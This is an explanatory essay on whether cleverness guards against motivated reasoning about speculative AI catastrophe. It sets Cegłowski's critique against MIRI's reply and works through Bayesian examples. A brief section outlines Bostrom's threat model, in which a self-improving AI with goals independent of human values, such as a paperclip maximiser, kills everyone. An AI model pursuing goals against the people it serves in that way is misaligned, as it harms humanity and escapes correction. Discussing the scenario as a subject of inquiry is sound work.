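# Does intelligence protect against motivated reasoning about speculative catastrophic risk?

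## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Some people who have thought hard about artificial intelligence believe that it could one day destroy humanity. Many of them are very clever, and their critics and defenders disagree about what that shows. In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, one of the critics, gave a talk in Zagreb that he published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He suggested that very clever people may be especially open to something like a religious conversion about the dangers of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making advanced AI safe, published a reply in 2017. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* holds that arguments should be judged by their content, regardless of who believes them.

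The exchange mixes three questions:

1. Does intelligence reduce motivated reasoning, that is, reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion?
2. How much evidence should people ask for before they believe in a speculative catastrophic risk, meaning a possible disaster of very large scale that has no direct precedent and that its proponents argue for mainly by theory?
3. Does worry about such a risk crowd out present problems, so that the attention, money or effort spent on it reduces what they receive?

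Psychologists can study how intelligence relates to bias through experiments on topics unrelated to AI. Probability theory addresses how much evidence a claim needs. Researchers could measure whether one concern crowds out others in news coverage and budgets without any opinion on whether the catastrophe is coming. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if clever people constantly fooled themselves, a clever person's argument about AI could still be sound. A sound worry could also draw money away from a more urgent one.

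### Bostrom's argument

The argument in dispute comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Cegłowski reduces it to six premises: (1) thinking minds exist; (2) the brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, so people could in principle build something that does the same work; (3) many kinds of mind are possible, and no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level; (4) computers can still become much smaller and faster; (5) a machine mind would run at the speed of electronics and could alter itself without the years that a person needs to learn anything; and (6) an AI would improve itself, each improvement would make the next one easier, and the machine would soon be far more intelligent than its makers. MIRI accept this outline but correct the last step: Bostrom claims only that self-improvement is a useful means to many goals,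 not that every intelligent machine will pursue it. The argument for danger depends on a further claim, that a mind's abilities and its goals are independent, so a machine can grow more powerful without growing kinder. In the usual illustration, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips kills everyone because human bodies contain usable iron. Humans could go extinct unless the designers give such a machine values close to human ones and those values survive every redesign. Extinction is the most obvious kind of existential risk, a term that also covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

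### Motivated reasoning, myside bias, error and overconfidence

Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two kinds of goal that people bring to a question. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is. Experimenters create this goal by, for example, telling people they will have to justify their judgments to others. In one experiment, people who were told this wrote more complex descriptions of strangers, predicted the strangers' answers to a personality test better, and were less overconfident in their predictions. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Both kinds of reasoning are motivated in a loose sense, but Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, note that psychologists usually use "motivated reasoning" only for cases in which a directional goal dominates.

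Kunda argues that people cannot believe something merely because they want to. They search their memory for facts and rules of inference that would support the conclusion they want, don't notice that the search is lopsided, and so keep what she calls an "illusion of objectivity". They also need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't find one, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. She and a colleague showed students a person who had just got a perfect score in a history quiz. Some students expected to have him as a partner, others as an opponent. The future opponents rated him as less able than the future partners did, and justified this by rating the average student as better at the quiz and attributing more of his score to luck. Their wish affected their judgment, but they still rated him better than average.

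An everyday example shows how motivated reasoning differs from related ways of thinking. A woman who drinks six cups of coffee a day reads an article reporting that caffeine is dangerous for women. She wants it to be wrong, so she asks how large the sample was and whether people report their coffee drinking honestly. Those are good questions, but her reasoning is motivated because she would not have asked them about an article praising coffee. Kunda tested almost exactly this case. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found such an article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risk as serious. Men, whom the article did not threaten, showed no such difference. Since the men presumably had much the same beliefs about caffeine as the women, belief alone does not explain the result well.

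Now suppose the woman gave up coffee years ago and has nothing to lose, but has always thought it harmless. She may still judge the study harshly because its conclusion looks wrong to her. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) defines myside bias as evaluating evidence, generating it and testing hypotheses in a way that favours one's prior opinions. Under that definition, a person can show myside bias without wanting the opinion to be true. The definition also covers some reasonable behaviour, since a person with good grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts it.

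The woman makes a plain error if she reads that caffeine doubles the risk of a rare disease and concludes that half of all coffee drinkers will get it. She would make the same mistake about a drink she had never heard of, and it could frighten her as easily as reassure her. Overconfidence concerns how strongly she holds her conclusion. If she is 99 per cent sure that coffee is safe, but people who are that sure on such evidence are right only 70 per cent of the time, she is overconfident even if coffee is safe.

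The wish and the prior belief are the hardest of these to separate, because most people, like the six-cup drinker, believe what they would also like to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Celniker and Ditto tried to separate them. They asked people what they believed about a policy and, separately, whether they supported it, then had them judge the methods of a fictitious study. Belief and preference both contributed to the bias. This doesn't settle the question, since people may hold the belief because of the preference. Much of the evidence offered for motivated reasoning is therefore, strictly speaking, evidence of myside bias.

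The distinction matters for AI risk because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. A critic who accuses worried people of motivated reasoning has to name some other wish, such as to do important work or to keep their place among friends who share the worry. Sceptics have wishes as well. An investor in AI companies would like the technology to be safe, and someone proud of being hard-headed would not want to be seen fearing AI. Hutmacher and colleagues think that motivated reasoning is probably strongest where a belief is part of a person's identity, which can be true on either side. Kunda describes a check that anyone can apply, which is to ask how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite result. This question removes people's bias against research that contradicts their views on capital punishment, whereas telling them to be objective does not help.

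### Intelligence and rationality

Intelligence here means cognitive ability, as measured by intelligence tests or stand-ins such as university entrance scores. Numeracy is narrower, the ability and disposition to use quantitative information. Both differ from rationality, which means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting sensibly on them. Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for a lack of rationality despite adequate intelligence, and he illustrates the gap with a puzzle in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? More than 80 per cent of people say that nobody can tell. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. Most people can work this out once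 told to consider every possibility, but few do so unprompted, and people with high IQs are only slightly more likely to.

Stanovich puts the correlation between IQ and avoiding such mental shortcuts at 0.20 to 0.30, and the correlation between IQ and knowledge of tools such as probability at 0.25 to 0.35. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in IQ are associated with about 9 per cent of the variation in the other quantity, so many intelligent people can still reason badly.

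Protection against bias also depends on decoupling, which means setting one's own opinion aside while judging an argument or evidence. A person may be able to do this well but never think to do it.

Protection could be measured by the gap between heavy and light coffee drinkers' ratings of the caffeine article. If intelligence protects against motivated reasoning, the gap should narrow as test scores rise. If it has no effect, the gap should stay the same, and if it makes motivated reasoning worse, the gap should widen. General accuracy is not enough to show protection, because clever readers could misread fewer statistics and still favour their own side as much as anyone. Kunda's account is compatible with all three outcomes. An able person may notice that a convenient justification is weak, but may also find a plausible one where someone else would have run out of ideas and accepted the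 unwelcome conclusion. Kunda suspected that even a strong wish to be accurate could increase the bias of a person who also wants a particular answer, because the extra effort goes into better justifications. Nobody had seriously tested this in 1990. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, later findings on ability conflict. Some researchers report less motivated reasoning among people who reason well about science, while others report that such people use their skill to rationalise what they already think.

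### Inside and outside views

Even if we can't tell whether believers are biased, we can still ask whether their belief is likely to be true, by taking either the inside view or the outside view. Taking the inside view means judging a claim by its own arguments and details, while taking the outside view means looking at how similar claims, or similar groups of believers, have turned out. In Idle Words, Cegłowski gives the example of robed strangers who come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking the inside view would ask how they know and what they have seen. Someone taking the outside view would consider the poor record of similar groups that have set a date for the end of the world.

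The inside view's reliability depends on how well the listener can spot a bad argument, while the outside view's depends on which cases one counts as similar. For example, people who fear AI resemble followers of doomsday sects in some respects, but in others they resemble engineers who warn that a bridge is unsafe.

### Priors, likelihood ratios and expected value

Probability theory gives both views a place. The prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence in question, and a track record of similar claims is one way to set it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining them is simplest in odds:

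odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Stanovich gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 100 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 20. For a person chosen at random, the odds of having the disease start at 1 to 999 and rise to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 per cent. People most often answer 95 per cent. If the patient's symptoms had already raised the chance to one in ten, the same positive result would bring it to about 69 per cent.

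A persuasive argument is evidence of the same kind, and its weight depends on how often people make equally persuasive arguments for false conclusions. Someone who has been convinced by several contradictory histories has learned that false accounts convince him very often. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for the resulting policy of not being moved by arguments one cannot reliably check.

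A risk can be important even if its probability is low. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a disaster would kill eight billion people, and a research programme would lower its probability by one in a million. The programme's expected benefit is 8,000 lives, more than that of a health programme certain to save 1,000. But if the true reduction is one in a billion, the expected benefit is only eight lives. The choice between the programmes therefore depends on a difference in probability that nobody has a way of measuring.

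### Why speculative catastrophes are a hard case

A forecast can be sound even without a precedent. Cegłowski recalls that before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood, so the physicists could calculate that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski thinks the study of minds has no theory of that quality and compares the field to alchemy. MIRI also considers the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI a serious problem. It argues that people have to rely on abstract argument about existential risks because nobody can run the full experiment, though they can test parts of the argument along the way.

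These conditions also make it unusually easy for wishes to influence beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues note that motivated reasoning works best when the information is ambiguous, and that practical life normally limits it, as when a man who overrates himself as a runner soon loses a race. A person who is wrong about superintelligence, in either direction, may wait decades for a correction. If they dismissed a real danger of extinction, the correction will come too late to help.

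## The case that clever people are easily led into believing in doomsday

When events will not correct a belief for decades, the person who holds it has to rely on how convincing the arguments seem. Cegłowski has reason to distrust his own sense of being convinced. In his twenties in Vermont, he often drove home from the airport through an hour of dark forest, listening to a late-night radio host interview conspiracy theorists. He would get home terrified, or pull over under a street light, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. In Idle Words he says that reading about superintelligent AI gives him the same feeling.

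### When being convinced is weak evidence

Cegłowski imagines robed strangers who arrive at a house and announce that a UFO will come in two years. They argue so well that after an hour the householder cannot fault anything they say and has never believed anything so strongly. But they also live in a remote compound and speak in unison, which suggests a cult, given what the householder knows about such groups. The strangers have a brilliant argument for ignoring that impression too. Cegłowski replies that this argument belongs to the inside view like the rest, so it gives the householder no independent reason to trust them.

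The example depends on how often skilled recruiters convince people of things that are false. Suppose that in an hour they convince nine listeners in ten when their message is true and six in ten when it is false. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a householder who first gave the UFO one chance in a million should now give it about 1.5 in a million, however certain they feel.

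Cegłowski found a name for this predicament in an essay by Scott Alexander, who had run into it while reading crackpot history. The current version of the essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* on Slate Star Codex, is a lightly edited repost from 2019. A friend had complained to Alexander that few people have the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they accept the conclusion of a valid argument even if it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that more people having this skill would be a terrible idea.

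When Alexander was young, he read *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and found it so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they were so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. Then the replies to the rebuttals made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. Several more rounds left him no wiser. He got out of this cycle by reading other crackpots, who explained Noah's flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors of archaeology rather than spend thirty years learning enough to judge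 for himself.

Alexander argues that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, an argument's convincingness is no evidence either way, and he should keep his prior. If someone brings him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age worked quite differently from what historians believe, he will say that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind at all. That refusal is right only if true and false arguments convince him equally often, because if true ones do so even slightly more often, he should move slightly. But he applies the policy narrowly, to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases.

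He acknowledges that the policy has a drawback. Someone who rejects whatever sounds weird will keep the beliefs of the people around them, including a belief in astrology if those people find it weird to doubt it.

In Alexander's essay, intelligence matters because it affects how often people lose arguments. He thinks he could make the average uneducated person look foolish on most topics. Such a person could be talked into anything by a politician, a crooked businessman or a charming suitor, so the sensible defence is to refuse any belief that sounds strange. A very clever person loses fewer arguments and has less reason to learn that defence. Alexander observes that the smartest people he knows are also the best at "taking ideas seriously", which means following an argument through and acting on its conclusion. He suggests this is because only very clever people can do it for long without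 a disaster that would teach them to stop, not because it takes intelligence to overcome a natural reluctance.

Alexander applies the idea to terrorists, recalling a study that found them to be disproportionately well-off and college-educated, with many engineers among them. One explanation he had heard is that engineering trains people to think questions have right and wrong answers that follow from a few simple formulae, which suits fundamentalism. He adds that a sufficiently smart engineer has never been "burned" by an argument above his skill level. When such an engineer hears a good argument for terrorism, he concludes that he should become a terrorist, whereas someone who has been burned more often thinks that people can prove anything with arguments and doesn't act on it.

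Alexander has no data on how often engineers lose arguments, and other evidence only partly supports his suggestion. Gambetta and Hertog, in *Engineers of jihad*, confirm that people with engineering backgrounds are overrepresented among Islamist radicals. But they find engineers absent from left-wing extremism, where students of the humanities and social sciences are prominent. If engineers were simply easy to convince, Marxists should have convinced some of them too. This suggests that a doctrine has to suit the people it attracts, so their temperament or wishes probably matter as well as their inexperience of losing arguments.

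Alexander's example of healthy caution is the medical profession. He once heard someone complain both that doctors ignore exciting new studies and that between 50 and 90 per cent of medical studies are wrong. The high error rate is why doctors wait for studies to be repeated and for institutions to sift the results. A theory about an obscure chemical in the body can sound very convincing to non-specialists even when it is very wrong.

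Even so, he is glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments. They are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks they are the only people who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong and make others willing to consider that possibility. Most of the time he regards people's general reluctance to trust arguments as a useful safeguard.

Cegłowski applied Alexander's essay to AI risk. The essay itself does not mention worry about AI, which Alexander shares. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), published on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, compares the estimates of people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, and its title places him among the less pessimistic of them. A later book review on the same blog considers the objection that the danger depends on a chain of assumptions, each of which might fail.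 Alexander calls this a reasonable answer and then explains what he thinks is wrong with it.

### What belief in superintelligence offers

Cegłowski makes technical objections to Bostrom's argument. For example, he argues that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it can increase without limit, that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that AI has advanced through large amounts of data rather than by redesigning itself. He also makes what he calls outside arguments, about how the belief affects the people who hold it. These have lasted well as rhetoric. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk to new readers, almost ten years after he gave it.

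Cegłowski begins with grandiosity. Bostrom asks his readers to picture all the happiness of one life as a teardrop. The lives that depend on a good outcome, he writes, could fill the Earth's oceans with such tears every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski calls this a heavy thing to lay on a twenty-year-old developer. A programmer who accepts it has reason to think his own work matters more than work on malaria, war or global warming. Whether stakes that large should outweigh a tiny probability is a question about expected value, but working on them is certainly flattering. Cegłowski had heard something similar under communism, when people were told to put up with shortages because fixing the world had to come first.

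He also thinks the belief is a form of religion. Its followers do not start by believing in God. They imagine building a machine that knows everything and can do anything, and that will be kind if the programmers do their job properly and a devil if they don't. This allows even committed atheists to "rationalize their way into the comforts of faith". There is an urgent need to act, and a need for money. There is also eternal life, to which Cegłowski counts four routes:

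1. A friendly AI invents medical nanotechnology, which keeps the body young.
2. The AI scans brains, including those of frozen corpses, and the people live on inside a computer.
3. The AI reconstructs the dead from records and from other people's memories of them.
4. If the world is already a simulation, somebody persuades whoever runs it to restore the dead from a backup.

The wish for immortality is a poor explanation for belief in doom. A superintelligence could satisfy that wish only if it treated people well, so someone who longs to live for ever has a motive to believe that superintelligence is possible and will be friendly, not that it will kill everyone. Self-importance explains the fear better, because people can hope to be heroes by saving humanity only if they think extinction is possible but preventable.

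Cegłowski also objects to long chains of abstract reasoning. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it is interesting, fun to think about and inaccessible to experiment. He thinks people who reach preposterous conclusions by such reasoning, and feel sure of them, are the wrong people to run a culture. The string theory comparison was more apt in 2016 than it is today, because researchers can now experiment on capable AI systems, though still not on a superintelligence.

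The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, makes a milder version of the complaint and shows how a chain of reasoning that seems sound can fail. Some economists argue that governments should raise their revenue by taxing the value of land. The supply of land is fixed, they reason, so the tax cannot distort decisions as a tax on wages does. In practice, though, somebody has to measure what a plot is worth, and the inefficiency may come back in at that point because the concept of land value is too crude. Sempere suspects that the concepts used to predict AI catastrophe have the same weakness. Many of the arguments he first absorbed were about idealised reasoning machines, which do not much resemble the neural networks that companies went on to build, and he does not know which of the old fears carry over.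 His distrust lowers his estimate of the chance of doom, but he still puts it at around 10 per cent.

The rationalist community, which formed around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, offers some evidence of what happens when clever people reason without outside checks. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in August 2025, describes perhaps half a dozen small groups within the community that adopted very strange beliefs. One of them, the Zizians, has links to six violent deaths. Brennan, a member of the community, interviewed ten people with connections to such groups. Those who knew Leverage Research recalled that its staff first used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass from one person to another. Over time many of the staff came to believe the occult was real, until even deciding whose turn it was to fetch the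 groceries meant working around beliefs about demons and magic. Groups that wrote for publication, learned to program or built things tended to stay healthy, unlike groups that held ten-hour conversations about psychology and one another.

That contrast supports Cegłowski's worry about unchecked reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about cleverness. Most members of the troubled groups were in precarious positions, with some mentally ill, traumatised or unemployed, and they might have come to harm in other communities too. Not all of them had reasoned their way in, either. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that they let others think for them, though not the usual authorities. Brennan also calls the wider community remarkably functional and credits the same habit of taking ideas seriously with correct early views about Covid-19 and some of the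 first warnings about AI.

Cegłowski's last argument about bias is that the field "incentivizes crazy". He says that people with more outlandish ideas earn more credibility among enthusiasts, because such ideas show the courage to follow a train of thought to its end. His only examples are a few famous people, such as Ray Kurzweil, who believes he will never die.

Sempere reports feeling a subtler pressure in his own circle to treat one method of estimating the risk, which tends to give lower figures, as refuted. He wanted to give the refutation only some weight. He has noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to think the risk is higher, and he suspects that leaders there treat belief in high risk as a mark of rationality. He says that cutting people off from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to accept unusual beliefs, both true and false.

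The newcomers may also have heard better arguments after they arrived, or moved because they already half believed. Sempere quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. After leaving, the co-founder said that a usually hidden aim was "luring people into being scared about AI risk". This is one person's recollection, and Brennan gives a kinder account, in which the Center tested its techniques on outside volunteers and dropped those that did not seem to help.

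### Claims about motive and claims about persuadability

Alexander had nothing to gain from Velikovsky being right. He was easy to persuade, and the lack of practice at losing arguments that he attributes to clever people would make them easy to persuade too. If he is right, a good enough argument should convince them of a dull or unwelcome falsehood as easily as an exciting one. They would often be wrong, but not because of motivated reasoning.

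A person who wants to matter, or not to die, would have what Kunda calls a directional goal, a wish to reach a particular conclusion, and would be harder to convince of an equally well-argued claim that offered neither importance nor eternal life. A person who seeks status through boldness is also motivated, but wants the esteem of friends and may not care what the conclusion is. Among people who admire caution, the same person's opinions should become more cautious. A group can also end up with leaders who hold wild views without changing anyone's mind, because it listens most to members who already held such views.

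Skill at finding reasons doesn't make people want to believe something, but it can help them justify a belief they already want to hold. Kunda found that wishful reasoners still need a respectable justification, so a clever atheist who would like to live for ever may find one where someone less able would have given up. The same skill could help a person who merely has a strong prior opinion to defend it, which would be myside bias. Cegłowski says that believers in superintelligence can "argue you into the ground", and if so they can also convince listeners who never wanted the conclusion.

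Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether clever people use their ability in this way, though on subjects other than AI. Cegłowski and Alexander rely on their own observations, Cegłowski of the industry he works in and Alexander of himself and his friends. Both mostly meet clever people, so they can't easily see how less clever people respond to the same arguments.

### Why a crowd of clever believers proves little

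Cegłowski's suspicion of clever minds starts from the fact that many believers are "freakishly smart". But this would also be true if clever people were simply more likely to come across the argument.

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 10,000 count as clever. The argument that AI will destroy humanity circulates mainly on technical blogs and in software companies. Half of the clever people hear it, but only one in twenty of the others do. It convinces one in ten of the people who hear it, clever or not.

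| | Clever people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the town | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Hear the argument | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Come to believe it | 500 | 450 |
| Believers as a share of the group | 5% | 0.5% |

A tenth of the town's people are clever, and they are ten times as likely to believe as everyone else, so they make up more than half of the believers. But cleverness makes no difference to how easily the argument convinces people.

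Cleverness could even protect people against the argument. Suppose it convinces only 6 per cent of the clever people who hear it and 10 per cent of the others who hear it. The town then has 300 clever believers and 450 others. Clever people make up 40 per cent of the believers, four times their share of the population, so a visitor who met the believers would probably conclude, wrongly, that intelligence makes people easier to convince.

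The useful comparison is between clever and less clever people who have heard the same argument. Even this could mislead, because people choose what to read, and someone who finishes a long book about AI probably found the first chapter plausible. A researcher could avoid this problem by picking people at random and giving them all the full argument. If the clever ones then believed it more often, Cegłowski's explanation might be right, but it might also be that the argument is sound and hard to follow.

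The filtering continues after people first hear the argument. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes Philip Trammell's account of this process, in which people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How compelling each person finds the round depends on its true strength plus a random error. Those who find it too weak leave, and the rest go on to the next round.

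Suppose that 1,000 people hear the first of five steps in an argument, that each step convinces 70 per cent of those who hear it, and that the unconvinced leave. The fifth step reaches 240 people and convinces 168 of them. Whether or not the conclusion is true, the believers can truthfully say that seven in ten of those who heard the whole argument accept it, although 832 of the original 1,000 do not. They can also truthfully tell a sceptic who rejects any one step that most people who considered that step found it sound.

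The same process affects which arguments get written down. Sempere knows of a small, intelligent community that has spent years developing the case for danger from AI, but of none that has put as much effort into the case against. A member of his forecasting group pointed out that someone whose first reaction is that the risk cannot exceed one in a million will not make a career of saying so. Neuroscientists, engineers and policy specialists may each leave for different reasons, and believers will have a good answer to each reason because the person who left never spent years improving it. A reader replying to Noosphere89 said he had become more worried about AI over four years, partly because the critics he read did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for the argument, but only limited evidence, since selection would produce weak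 critics anyway.

This kind of selection can happen around a true belief as easily as a false one. The forecasters in Sempere's group compared AI risk with Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith far outnumber full-time opponents and have a reply to every common objection. One of them added that when he was young, people defending evolution against creationists had a similar stock of replies.

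## The case that the arguments must be judged on their content

Defenders of Christianity and defenders of evolution both have ready replies to every common objection, so anyone who wants to know which side is right has to examine the replies. In its answer to Cegłowski, MIRI asks people to treat AI risk the same way. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* credits the answer to Matthew Graves, a newly hired staff writer, but MIRI's website now lists the author as Matthew Gray.

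Gray accepts that people should doubt an idea more if it looks weird or its supporters look like cranks, but he thinks this evidence loses most of its weight once people have heard the arguments. He imagines two people who both look vaguely like cranks. One expects UFOs to land in Greenland within a hundred years but can't give good reasons. The other expects artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can think as broadly as a person, within the same period, and can give good reasons. Someone who has heard them both out learns little more from how they look.

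### Objections that work against true claims

Many people have believed that they could fly, and most of them were wrong. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because of that record would have lost, since the result depended on physics and engineering, not on how often people fool themselves. Gray also asks readers to suppose that Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose admirers credit him with saving a billion lives through better wheat, had predicted this achievement. A listener taking the outside view would have dismissed him, because almost nobody in history could truthfully make that claim. But the same objection applies to everyone who makes it, so a listener can't use it to identify the one who is right.

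Gray chose both examples knowing how they turned out. Before the Wright brothers, a person who bet against everyone claiming to have built a flying machine would have won nearly every time. His better point is that being wrong about every "first" does little harm when experiments are easy to run, because a demonstration will soon correct the mistake. People cannot test claims about human extinction that way.

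In MIRI's reply, Gray concludes that a useful objection is one that works better against false claims than against true ones. The reply gives the example of two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another who says that 2 + 2 = 5. A heckler's shout of "you're a clown" applies equally to both. But if the heckler subtracts 2 twice from each side of their equations, the second clown's becomes 0 = 1, which is absurd, while the first clown's remains true.

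He applies this to Cegłowski's comparison with religion. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and people have to look at the arguments and the results to tell which one does. Similarly, no one would decide how much to spend on securing nuclear weapons by asking whether Leó Szilárd, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb, had an appealing temperament.

By Gray's own test, though, the outside view has some value, unlike the objection "you're a clown." Pointing out that a group resembles a cult is a weak objection, but it works somewhat better against false beliefs than true ones if such groups gather around false beliefs more often.

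Gray also answers Cegłowski's technical objections. Cegłowski claims that complex minds will have complex motives, and Gray replies that a corporation can have an elaborate organisation and detailed plans while pursuing the simple goal of making money. Cegłowski also complains that nobody has defined intelligence. Gray replies that the argument doesn't depend on the word, only on the observation that some problem-solving abilities are very general. Whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines also makes them better at particle physics, and it evolved for neither purpose. Finally, Cegłowski had pointed out that AI was improving mainly through more data rather than by redesigning itself. Gray thinks that may be true, but says it is a reason to expect a longer wait rather than to put off research.

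He ends by naming propositions about the world that would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any one of them:

1. A mind's values and its abilities are independent, so it can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power.
3. More computational ability can help a system to improve itself, and the resulting feedback loop could double its ability in a time closer to weeks than to years.
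4. People have strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that approximately maximise whatever objective they are given.
5. Human empathy, moral reasoning and restraint depend partly on special features of the brain that general problem-solving doesn't need, so it would be easier to build a problem-solver without empathy than with it.

None of these propositions is about the people who believe them. A critic could accept everything Cegłowski says about programmers' vanity and still have no reason to reject the fourth, for example. Showing that self-improvement takes decades would weaken the case even if every believer were modest and well adjusted. Gray admits that the list is incomplete and that the two sides would need a longer exchange to agree on what matters most.

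### Argument and authority

Gray's claim that argument "screens off" authority follows *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Read the Sequences), a December 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI. In the essay, a man called Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and another from a teenage delinquent. With nothing else to go on, he gives the geologist's claim a probability of 90 per cent and the boy's 10 per cent. Both then present full technical cases, which are equally good and have references that check out, so Arthur now has little reason to prefer the geologist.

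Knowing people's credentials doesn't make the quality of their arguments irrelevant. If a listener hears a strong argument from one person and a weak one from another, and then learns that the two have the same credentials, the listener should still strongly prefer the claim with the strong argument.

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. It runs for 10 per cent of the night, and while it is running the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9 per cent probability to the pavement being slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night should not change the answer, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Yudkowsky puts truth, argument and expert opinion in a similar chain:

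truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have better arguments, and experts tend to believe claims with better arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists. Once Arthur knows how good the argument is, the expert's belief tells him nothing more:

P(true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(true, given the argument)

Yudkowsky says this holds only if Arthur knows enough to follow the technical case, which is otherwise just "impressive noises" to him. Even then, authority still counts for a little, because a good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. Yudkowsky says people should trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability slightly more than they trust him, even when both make the same statement. But he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and there the algebra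 mattered more than Jaynes's fifty extra years of experience.

### A worked example

A cult-like following counts against a claim much as an expert's support counts for it. If 1,000 of 10,000 alarming claims were true, a listener who knew nothing else about one of them should give it a prior probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose that 80 per cent of true claims have a strong argument, but only 2 per cent of false ones do. A strong argument then has a likelihood ratio of 40. Suppose also that weak arguments repel careful people, so that half of the claims with weak arguments have a cult-like following, compared with 8 per cent of those with strong arguments.

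| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Strong argument | 800 | 180 |
| Strong argument and cult-like following | 64 | 14 |
| Weak argument and cult-like following | 100 | 4,410 |

A listener who knows only that a claim has a cult-like following should become more doubtful of it. About 16 per cent of the true claims and about 49 per cent of the false ones have such a following, so the likelihood ratio is about one third. This lowers the odds that the claim is true from 1:9 to 1:27, or from a probability of 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

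Now the listener studies the argument and correctly judges it to be strong. Of the 78 claims in the table with both a strong argument and a cult-like following, 64 are true, or 82 per cent. The figure is also 82 per cent among all claims with strong arguments, so the cult-like following no longer affects the probability. It was a bad sign only because it suggested a weak argument, and the listener now knows that the argument is strong. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 27 by 40 gives a probability of about 60 per cent, which is too low because it still counts the following against the claim.

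This is the strongest form of Gray's case, and it depends on a listener who never mistakes a weak argument for a strong one. The sceptic replies that most people can't reliably tell a sound argument from a clever false one, a point Cegłowski took from Scott Alexander's essay. A poor judge is almost as likely to be convinced by a false argument as by a sound one, so being convinced has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gives them little evidence.

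Among the claims with cult-like followings, a listener who accepts every strong argument and one weak argument in ten would accept 78 claims with strong arguments, of which 64 are true, and 451 with weak arguments, of which 10 are true. Only 14 per cent of the claims this listener accepts would be true. The next table gives this percentage for other listeners.

| Weak arguments that fool the listener | Likelihood ratio of being convinced | Chance the claim is true, if the listener is convinced | The same, if the claim also has a cult-like following |
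|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 82% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 27 | 75% | 53% |
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 44% | 14% |
| Half | 1.8 | 16% | 5% |
| All | 1 | 10% | 4% |

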